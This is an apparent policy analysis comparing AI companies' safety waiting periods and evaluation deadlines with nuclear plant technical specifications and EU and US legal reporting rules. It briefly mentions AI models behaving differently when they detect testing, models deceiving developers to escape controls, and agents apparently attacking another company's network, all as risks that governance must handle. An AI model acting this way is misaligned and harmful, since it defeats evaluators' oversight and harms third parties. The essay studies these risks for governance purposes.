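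The first measure is an experimental waiting period. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to let researchers examine the model before it contributes to the next generation, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt.

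That exemption makes sense, because staff can hardly examine a model without running it, and a better model may also help them find flaws in the company's defences. But safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. If a team uses the new model to build more reliable training tasks, for example, the next model may become both safer and more capable.

As CNA describes the rule, the wait ends after 14 days, whatever the researchers find. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. That would change the rule for later models, but it would not extend the wait for a particular model because a test went badly or took too long.

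Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, which would give more time for a model that worried the testers. The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator in check and that the rules would favour companies with large legal teams. The power to extend the wait does need limits, but without that power the law would have the same flaw as the 14-day rule.

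Outsiders can't currently confirm that Anthropic is keeping to the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but does not promise that anyone will check the wait or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that speed limits on self-improvement in general are harder to verify than the missile limits in arms treaties. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes.

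The objection is weaker for a wait than for a limit on the rate of progress, because an inspector with access to the company's records would only need to know which jobs used which model. OpenAI's Control Room already identifies the job behind each request, so logging this is technically possible. Getting inspectors access to the records is harder. thezvi observes that the companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

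### The six-week delay

The other measure is a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the main training run, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training technique, it now assesses whether the technique is safe and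 whether staff could still monitor the resulting model.

If the company builds defences against theft before it starts training, they can protect even a model that has already crossed a threshold by the time training ends. The delay has both a minimum length and a condition, unlike the 14-day wait.

Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the condition, and it has not published a version that others could test. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic's products kept shipping on schedule. The delay could still be worthwhile, since its purpose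 was to protect the next model.

### Earlier holds

Anthropic had held models back before. Amodei wrote in October that it had held Mythos back from February to June, giving up much of a lead of several months. That hold applied to public release. A company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so it is unclear from his account whether Claude Mythos Preview also had a waiting period before internal use.

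The November announcement offers better evidence of an internal hold. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, and Sambad English reports that it limited a model's internal use while testing continued. Neither names the model or gives the length of the hold. Limiting a model's use until tests are complete is stricter than waiting 14 days, if the company uses the results to decide whether to lift the limits.

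### A nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much longer wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes it as one of four options for slowing frontier AI development. A company would have to wait, nine months in the example, before using a model for AI research. The other options are a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a cap on the existential risk that each company may create per month.

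Gan models a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Capability F rises from 0 to 1, and computing power doubles every six months. With a lag of ℓ months and a fixed share of computing power for research, progress at time t is proportional to:

10^F(t − ℓ) × √(computing power used for research)

With no lag, the period lasts 18 months. Gan finds that a lag of 21 months would delay progress by up to a year. The other figures below come from solving the same equations with shorter lags.

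| Lag on models used for research | Delay to the end of the period |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 3 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2.5 to 3.5 months |
| 9 months | About 7.5 months |
| 21 months | 12 months |

A short lag causes a delay longer than the lag because each improvement starts helping research a little later, which makes the next improvement arrive later still. A long lag causes a delay shorter than the lag because researchers continue to make progress with older models and growing amounts of computing power.

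These figures are illustrative. Gan took the main assumptions from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, and the figures cover a period that starts with AI much more capable of research than Anthropic says its models are now. Today a 14-day wait would probably slow progress by less than three weeks, because people still do much of the work.

A fixed lag determines when new capabilities arrive, but the danger at that point depends on how much safety research has achieved. In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, so a three-week delay would remove about 6% by the end of the period. If safety research were half as productive, the same delay would remove only about 3%, and the rule would not require the company to wait longer.

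A cap on monthly risk, by contrast, makes the company slow down until it has done enough safety research, which keeps the danger below the cap but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Gan calculates that a regulator can guarantee both the cap in this scenario and a delay of at most a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the model assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity. A cap also requires someone to estimate the probability of catastrophe, whereas a lag only requires an inspector to find out which AI model the researchers used. That is a strong practical argument for a lag, even though a lag controls the danger less directly.

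How a company uses the waiting period matters more than the wait itself. In one version of Gan's scenario, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then resumes development on the original path and gives its spare computing power to safety. The probability of catastrophe is about 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even though safety research is only about 70% as productive as in the main scenario. This version is hardly realistic, because it leaves no computing power for customers until the year ends, but a company that only waited would benefit far less from the delay.

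### What a fixed wait can replace

A fixed waiting period can spare staff from deciding whether to hold a model back before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The wait starts when training ends, a date the company can record, so staff don't have to detect that a model has crossed a threshold or agree on what the threshold means. They still have to decide whether a model advances the frontier, but that is easier to judge than whether it could help automate AI research. The wait delays harmless models unnecessarily, but applying it whether or not a model seems dangerous makes it harder for a hurried team to justify skipping it.

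The waiting period can't replace the tests. Business Standard points out that there is no common method for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor, so it is unclear what staff should look for in two weeks. The period may also be too short, since ten business days is half of what is considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European code. The wait also doesn't prompt a second test when someone gives the same model better tools months later.

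Safeguards take even longer. The unprepared company in the earlier calculation needed about 76 days to test a model and install them, so a wait of 14 or 60 days would be too short, but 90 days would be enough. During the wait, someone could steal the model, and the model could misbehave in any work that the rule allows.

Anthropic could fix much of this by combining the wait with a condition, as it did for its next training run. Staff would start using a new model for capability research only after waiting 14 days and completing a named set of tests with acceptable results. The 14-day minimum would protect testers from pressure to finish early, and the condition would extend the wait if 14 days turned out to be too few.

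## Nuclear plant rules for failed and missed safety tests

Nuclear power plants also test their safety equipment periodically, and it can fail between tests. In the United States, each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set out what equipment must work, how often staff must test it, and what they must do if it fails. These rules are legally binding, whereas an AI company can usually rewrite its own framework.

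The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard technical specifications that plants adapt, so an individual plant's values may differ from those below. The figures here come from Revision 5 of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, dated September 2021. The NRC lists this revision as current, alongside a version with later approved changes. In July 2026, the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, but the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not list changes to these deadlines among the major provisions.

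### A control rod out of position

A limiting condition for operation is a minimum requirement for running a nuclear plant safely. When the plant does not meet one, its operators must carry out a list of required actions, each with a deadline called a completion time.

For example, control rods slow the nuclear reaction when operators lower them into the reactor core. The rods move in groups, in small fixed steps, and each must stay within 12 steps of its group's intended position. Suppose a routine check finds one rod 15 steps out of position, and the senior operator on shift determines at 8 a.m. on Monday that the plant does not meet the condition.

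| Required action | Completion time | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the reactor still has enough shutdown margin, or start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons | 1 hour | Monday, 9 a.m. |
| Reduce power to 75% or less | 2 hours | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| Check the shutdown margin again | Every 12 hours | Monday, 8 p.m., then twice a day |
| Test how power is distributed in the core | 72 hours | Thursday, 8 a.m. |
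| Confirm that the safety analyses still hold with the rod out of position | 5 days | Saturday, 8 a.m. |

The operators can stop working through the list once the rod is back in position. If they miss a deadline, they have six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, where the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. They must also do this within six hours if two or more rods are out of position, even if they haven't missed a deadline.

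Operators get days to fix some problems because the plant has spare equipment. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that its standard specifications are designed to keep a plant safe even if any single component fails. The limiting conditions therefore require all the redundant components to work. If one of two pumps fails, the other can still do the job, but the plant no longer has a spare. The completion time limits how long the plant may run without one.

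If an AI company copies these deadlines, allowing 30 days to install a safeguard is comparable to allowing time to repair a spare pump only if other safeguards already protect against the same danger. A model that has crossed a threshold without any of the required safeguards is more like a plant where both pumps have failed.

### The default shutdown sequence

No list of required actions can cover every combination of failures. In one of the NRC's examples, operators have seven days to repair a failed pump, but the list has no action for a second pump failing in the meantime. A general rule called LCO 3.0.3 then applies. It also applies if operators have not carried out the listed actions and no other instruction covers the situation.

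Under this rule, operators must begin preparing to shut down within one hour. They must reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. In the standard version, hot shutdown means the reactor's coolant is below 350°F (177°C), and cold shutdown means it is no hotter than 200°F (93°C). All the deadlines run from the same moment, so the whole sequence takes at most 37 hours.

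The operators can stop the sequence early if they fix the problem. According to the NRC's explanatory notes, they can also stop if a listed action applies again and its completion time has not run out. For example, if they repair one of the two pumps, they return to the seven-day limit for a single failed pump. The seven days still run from the first failure, but can be extended by up to 24 hours if the operators repaired the pump that failed first.

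This prevents a second failure from giving the plant a new seven days. The NRC noticed that a plant could in theory alternate between different failures and never meet the limiting condition, so it requires plants to limit the total time the condition goes unmet. Anthropic's 2024 policy set no total time limit on interim safeguards.

The specifications make it easier to stop a reactor than to start one, as OpenAI's controls do for research jobs. They authorise the shutdown in advance, so operators do not need new permission. They also restrict operators from moving the reactor towards full operation while it fails a limiting condition, but explicitly exempt any change that is part of a shutdown.

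OpenAI's 2025 instruction to halt development at Critical was a simpler default than the NRC's rules, with no deadlines, order of steps or exception for safety work. The NRC lets operators return failed equipment to service, but only to test it or other equipment. A similar exception would have let OpenAI study Astra without interpreting the instruction more loosely than it was written.

### When a test is late

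Under the NRC's rules, failing to run a required test on time generally counts as failing to meet the limiting condition. The plant has to show that its equipment works, and the absence of a failed test is not enough. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risks from AI, recommends putting the same burden of proof on AI developers. Its proposal would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had positive evidence of safety.

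A rule called SR 3.0.2 lets plants wait up to 1.25 times the stated interval between tests, so a 12-hour check can be done as late as 15 hours and a 92-day test as late as 115 days. Each interval is counted from the previous test, so a plant that always used the full extension would run a 92-day test about three times a year instead of four. The NRC warns in its explanatory notes against using the extension repeatedly just for convenience.

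By this standard, Anthropic's set of tests that was three days late would have been on time, because a quarter of a three-month interval is about 23 days. But if the hypothetical AI company with a four-month buffer stretched every three-month interval by 25%, its chance of acting in time would fall from 100% to 87% with safeguards built beforehand, and from 50% to 40% without them.

### When nobody ran the test

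Another rule, SR 3.0.3, applies when staff discover that they missed a test's extended deadline. They may wait up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, before declaring that the plant fails the limiting condition. They may wait only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours. If the equipment fails the test, or the time runs out before they test it, they must make the declaration immediately.

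The delay starts when staff discover that they missed a test, not when the test was due. Suppose they last ran a 92-day test on 1 January. The next is due on 3 April, or 26 April with the extension, but nobody notices until 1 June that it was missed. The plant could then have until 1 September to run it, eight months after the previous test.

This rule used to be stricter. NRC staff had concluded that 24 hours was an acceptable limit in certain cases, and the rule later allowed 24 hours or one test interval, whichever was shorter. The Technical Specification Task Force's *Missed Surveillance Requirements*, a proposal from an industry group, proposed allowing whichever was longer and added the risk evaluation. The NRC approved this change for the Byron and Braidwood plants after their operator applied in November 2001. For a test due every 92 days, the maximum delay rose from 24 hours to 92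 days.

The longer delay is reasonable for equipment that almost always passes, since a missed test is more likely to be a scheduling mistake than a sign of danger. It would be a poor rule for an AI model that is still improving or gaining new tools, because its last result becomes less informative every week. A company could still set a separate deadline for late tests, but it should allow only the days or weeks needed to run the evaluation, and restrict the model until the evaluation is done.

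The NRC's rules also cover failures that staff discover between tests. If operators learn on day 20 of a 92-day interval that a rod is stuck, they cannot wait for the next test, because a known failure counts as a failed test. An AI company with a similar rule would treat a model as having crossed the threshold once it had clear evidence from real use, such as a successful attack, rather than wait for the next evaluation.

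### Who starts the clock

The completion time usually starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant does not meet a limiting condition. AI companies' deadlines also often start with a determination, but a nuclear plant has less room to delay it because many limiting conditions are numerical. An operator can compare a rod's position with the 12-step limit in moments, while deciding whether a model gives "significant" help to a novice can take weeks.

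Nuclear operators also face regular outside checks. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) requires inspectors to examine at least 30 to 35 samples of routine and post-maintenance tests a year at most sites, and budgets 181 to 207 hours per site. Inspectors do not have to witness every test, but plant staff know inspectors may check their records.

These checks matter more now that plants can have more control over their test schedules. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Guidance on Evaluating One-Time Surveillance Frequency Changes* (2020), the NRC approved a programme in 2009 that lets plant operators control test intervals that were set in the specifications. AI companies have also moved away from fixed intervals, but outsiders have much less access to the evidence behind the companies' new schedules.

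### How well the comparison works

AI governance researchers disagree about how much to take from nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic safety regulation is fairly optimistic about adapting established methods from nuclear power and other industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges that nuclear weapons are a weaker comparison because they involve centralised control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. However, it argues that these objections largely don't apply to civilian power plants.

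Similarly, the criticism in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concerns efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, not rules for testing equipment at a power plant. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* poses a more relevant challenge. It finds financial regulation a more illuminating model for continuous supervision, even though nuclear accidents more obviously resemble AI catastrophes.

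*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) raises the most specific objections. It describes nuclear power as a useful example of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails. But it points out that a reactor has a known safe state, that the failure rates of its equipment are easier to estimate, and that most plants use one of a fairly small number of well-understood designs.

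Failure rates affect how long a repair can safely take. Some plants may extend a seven-day completion time to as much as 30 days by calculating the risk from their current equipment. If something changes unexpectedly, they must recalculate within 12 hours or by the original deadline, whichever comes first. An AI company can also set a deadline of 7 or 30 days, but it has no comparable way to calculate how much risk the extra 23 days would add. It may not know how often its classifiers miss a new jailbreak, or how many attackers are looking for one.

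Nuclear tests are also easier to repeat than AI evaluations. In one standard test, staff drop each control rod from its highest position and check that it falls within about 2.2 seconds. An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and its score also depends on the testers' tools.

This makes it risky to trust a passing result as much as the NRC does. A company could follow its testing schedule exactly and still use tests that miss the dangerous ability. *Catastrophic Liability* warns against such superficial compliance and argues that rules should encourage companies to investigate new risks. An AI version of the nuclear rules would therefore need to let evaluators change their methods without letting the company postpone its deadlines.

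Reactors and AI models also differ in their safe states, and this difference is harder to overcome. Even a reactor in cold shutdown needs cooling because its fuel still gives off heat, but operators know what they have to keep doing. Stopping an AI model ends its current work and prevents further misuse through the company's service, but the weights still exist, and someone who stole them could run them elsewhere without the company's safeguards.

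An AI company would need to plan its own equivalent of cold shutdown. It might first disconnect the model from outside tools, then restrict it to isolated safety tests, and finally encrypt the weights and store them offline, with a deadline for each step. The company would have to build and test that storage beforehand, and storing the weights offline would not undo an earlier theft.

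## European and American legal deadlines when a model's risk changes

AI developers now face some binding deadlines, though far fewer than nuclear operators do. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

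Most deadlines in these laws start when a developer releases a model, learns of an incident, or realises that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. A model that crosses a capability threshold inside the company without harming anyone may not trigger any of them.

### Which models the European rules cover

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model qualifies, or after it becomes known that it will.

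A forecast can therefore start the notice period. If a company commits on 1 March to a training run that will pass the limit in June, its notice is due by 15 March. But the Commission learns from the notice only that a very large model is coming. If the model gains the ability to break into networks a year later, the company does not have to notify the Commission again under this rule.

*Article 55* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks from development, release and use, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article sets no interval between evaluations.

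These duties apply less clearly to a model that the company only uses internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. However, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market once the company builds it into its own working AI system. An exception covers purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for it.

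A company that uses an unreleased model to run its products is therefore probably covered, while one that only experiments with the model can more easily argue that it isn't. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, concludes that internal tools never meant for the market are still largely outside any formal regime.

The Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, though following the code is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which turns the Act's general duties into procedures. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta has not signed, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

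### Light tests, forecasts and margins

A signatory must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It can define these by time, training computation, stage of development, number of users, computation at the time of use, or the tools the model can access. These cover most of the ways a model can cross a threshold between full assessments. In the opening example, a trigger point for new tools would have prompted a test in February, when the engineers added the browser.

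But the company chooses its own trigger points, and the Code sets no maximum gap between them. A company that tested only after more training would have missed any effect of the browser. It would have had to justify that choice in its safety framework, which it must give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The framework must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of the company's models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. Suppose a company puts the chance of reaching the next tier at 10% within two months and 50% within five, and needs three months to build the safeguards. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, there is about a 23% chance that a model will reach the tier before the safeguards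 are ready, even if work starts today. The Code requires the forecast and an outline of the safeguards for each tier, but it does not require a start date for building them.

A signatory must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. This margin is broader than the buffers in earlier company policies. It must allow for improvements after the assessment, and also for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that someone may get around.

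For instance, the hypothetical alert at 68 points in the section on Google DeepMind would have to drop to 60 if past tests had underestimated similar models by 8 points. The Code requires only a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and gives no such figures.

Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this argument. For example, a company might write that its argument would fail if the model completed a particular simulated attack. The company would then find it harder to dismiss that result, because it would already have told the regulator that the result mattered.

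### Acting first and reporting later

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must act "prior to proceeding" by adding safeguards, repeating the assessment and possibly restricting or withdrawing the model.

This is stricter in one respect than a 30-day mitigation window, because it gives the company no time to carry on without safeguards. But the Code doesn't limit how long the company may take to reach its new determination, and the old finding that the risks were acceptable presumably stands until then.

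The duty to update a Model Report has a similar weakness. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety argument. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools and more computation during use. If the company intends to release a changed model, it must first finish the update and a full assessment. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem to finish the update, and must then give the AI Office access within five business days of the update being "confirmed", meaning it has passed the company's own approval process.

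Suppose a company becomes aware of a change on 1 June, takes three weeks to write the update and two more to approve it, and gets it to the AI Office a week later, on 13 July. Of those 42 days, only the seven between approval and delivery have a fixed limit. Anthropic's voluntary 30-day deadline also starts when the company makes its own determination, but it does limit the time for writing.

As a backstop, a company must update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A signatory acting in good faith may also deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

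The Code is much more precise about serious incidents. A company must send an initial report within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

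These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July. If the five-day rule applied, the initial report was due by 25 July, 14 days after the attack began.

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess a model and update its report, but it has no notification deadline of its own. Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability does not count as a near miss unless a serious incident almost happened.

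### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request changes. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a company's offer of safeguards legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission require access to model weights, source code and the computers that host the model, as well as any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make a company switch off logging that would reveal how the evaluators are testing the model.

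The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the company must appear at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement). By contrast, a company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

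This power requires an infringement, which limits its usefulness after a model crosses a capability threshold, because a model can become more dangerous without anyone breaking the law. A company that notices the change, restricts the model and adds safeguards has probably done what the Act requires, and the Commission is unlikely to know about a change that the company has missed. The power is most useful against a company that learns of the danger and continues as before.

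The Commission can request safeguards without finding an infringement, but only after its own evaluation, which takes time, has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogues are not enough. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that others have been pressing for strong enforcement.

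Dialogue makes sense while both sides are still learning what good tests look like, and the Office may have little choice. Christoph describes the unit that oversees these models as small and says there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

An independent scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*. This legal early-warning channel should work better for released models, which the panel's experts can study, than for a model that only one company's employees have seen.

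### American laws

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, as transparency legislation. They were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers could later write more precise rules.

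California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and manages risks from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

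The law also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they have notified the Office of another reasonable schedule.

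The second duty is unusual because it applies even when there has been no release or incident. But it covers only assessments the company has made, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has tested for.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents will be shorter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, again counted from when they determine that it occurred. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and its deadlines may differ from those of the other two states.

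In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful models before release (Geo News, 2026). That is slightly longer than the European Code's guideline of 20 business days for an evaluation. As Geo News describes it, the order does not provide for another review if a model improves after release. Amodei calls the order an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

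### The deadlines compared

The table lists the rules most relevant to a change in a model's risk. The Commission can use any of its powers to enforce the European duties, so the last column names only the most relevant power. The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories, and only as a way of showing that they comply with the Act.

| Rule and status | Triggering event | Start of the clock | Deadline | Required action | Authority's power |
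|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, in force | A model qualifies as having systemic risk, or will | The condition is met or foreseen | 2 weeks | Notify the Commission | Designate the model itself |
| EU Code, in force | Risks are unacceptable, or soon will be | The company's determination | Before proceeding | Restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, reassess | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
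| EU Code, in force | The safety argument no longer holds | The company becomes aware | "Reasonable" time, then 5 business days after approval | Reassess the model and update its report | Demand information, evaluate the model |
| EU Code, in force | One of the company's most capable public models has changed | The last report | 6 months | Update the report | Demand information, evaluate the model |
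| EU Code, in force | Serious incident | The company becomes aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Send an initial report | Order urgent interim measures if there is an apparent infringement |
| SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Report to the state or another authority | Seek civil penalties |
| SB 53, in force | Assessment of risk from internal use | The previous summary | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Send a summary to the state | Seek civil penalties |
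| Executive order, signed June 2026 | Planned release of a very powerful model | Before release | 30 days | Allow a preliminary review | Review the model |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | The company's determination | 72 hours | Report to the state | Seek civil penalties |

In Europe, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

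### A crossing six weeks after an assessment

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code completes a full assessment of an unreleased model on 5 October 2026 and finds the risks acceptable. On 16 November, after more training and with new tools, the model becomes able to break into well-defended networks. The company uses the model only for its own software work and has scheduled the next full assessment for 4 January 2027.

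The change has no legal effect on 16 November, because nobody knows about it yet. If the company's trigger points are based only on calendar time, it may not find out until the January assessment, 49 days later.

If new tools are a trigger point, the company runs a light test on 18 November and gets a worrying result two days later. Assuming the AI Act covers the model, the company must now either be able to show that the risks are still acceptable, or restrict the model and add safeguards before going further. But it does not have to tell the AI Office that the model has crossed a threshold. A company writes its first Model Report before release, so this model may not have a report to update.

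The AI Office might learn of the change indirectly. A material change in a model's capabilities is a reason to reassess the company's safety framework, and the company would have to send the Office any revised framework within five business days of approving it. The Office would also learn of the change if the model were a new version of one already on the market. The Code generally treats all versions as one model, so the company would have to update the existing report, but only within a "reasonable" time.

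A strong test result would not trigger an incident report to California because it is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law defines those incidents as harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death resulting from stolen weights or a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The company could mention the new ability in its quarterly summary if the November test counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it could send a summary in December based on the reassuring October result. The New York law would require no report in January, since there has been no incident, and the federal review would not begin until the company planned a release.

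Suppose the model breaks into another company's network on 7 December, and its developer finds out on 14 December. Under the Code, the initial report is due by 19 December. In California, a break-in that injures nobody may not have to be reported unless it causes catastrophic damage or involves the kind of deception described above. If it does, the company has until 29 December. The European authority therefore first learns of the dangerous ability 33 days after the crossing, and only because of the break-in.

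### Reporting a crossing before anyone is harmed

The simplest remedy would be to make the test result itself reportable. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse for internal models that would accept reports of dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. Reporting would be voluntary at first. Staff would pass each report to a specialist group, such as one on cybersecurity or biology, with a response agreed in advance. The group might isolate the model's network or revoke access to the model without first settling who was responsible.

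Mehta's second idea adapts the capital rules for banks, which must hold more capital against riskier assets. AI developers would instead have to provide more testing, time and independent review as a model became riskier. The main measure of risk is:

effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. If new tools raise a model's autonomy from 0.2 to 0.6 and the other factors stay the same, its score triples on the day it gets the tools, before anyone has run another test. The clearinghouse could then require stronger isolation, slower deployment or an outside audit.

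This is an advantage over waiting for the next evaluation, because a company can observe a change in permissions much more easily than a change in ability. But the score would not change if a new prompting method made a model better at hacking with the same tools and access. Mehta therefore adds a second trigger, which tightens controls at once if the result of a dangerous-capability test crosses a level declared in advance.

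Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break a model, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta counts 200 hours by a fully independent tester as 40 if the tester can only send the model requests, and as 200 if the tester has full access to the model's weights. Less-tested models would need larger buffers. Mehta acknowledges that these multipliers are placeholders, and nobody has shown that a particular score corresponds to a particular number of weeks before a model crosses a threshold.

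Mehta suggests two American agencies to run the clearinghouse, but neither has the legal power to make companies report. In Europe, the AI Office already receives safety reports, so Europe could add a capability notice without creating a new institution.

### Temporary orders to hold a model back

A regulator that receives a warning may also need to act on it. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under this proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Unlike the Commission's interim measures, this power would not require the company to have broken a rule.

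However, Amodei's outline focuses on release, and it calls for prompt reports of incidents but not of threshold crossings. Two of his four risks, loss of control and automated research, can cause harm while a model is still only used internally. To cover the hypothetical model above, a regulator would also need the power to restrict internal use.

Such a power could do a lot of damage if misused. Amodei wants to limit it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well.

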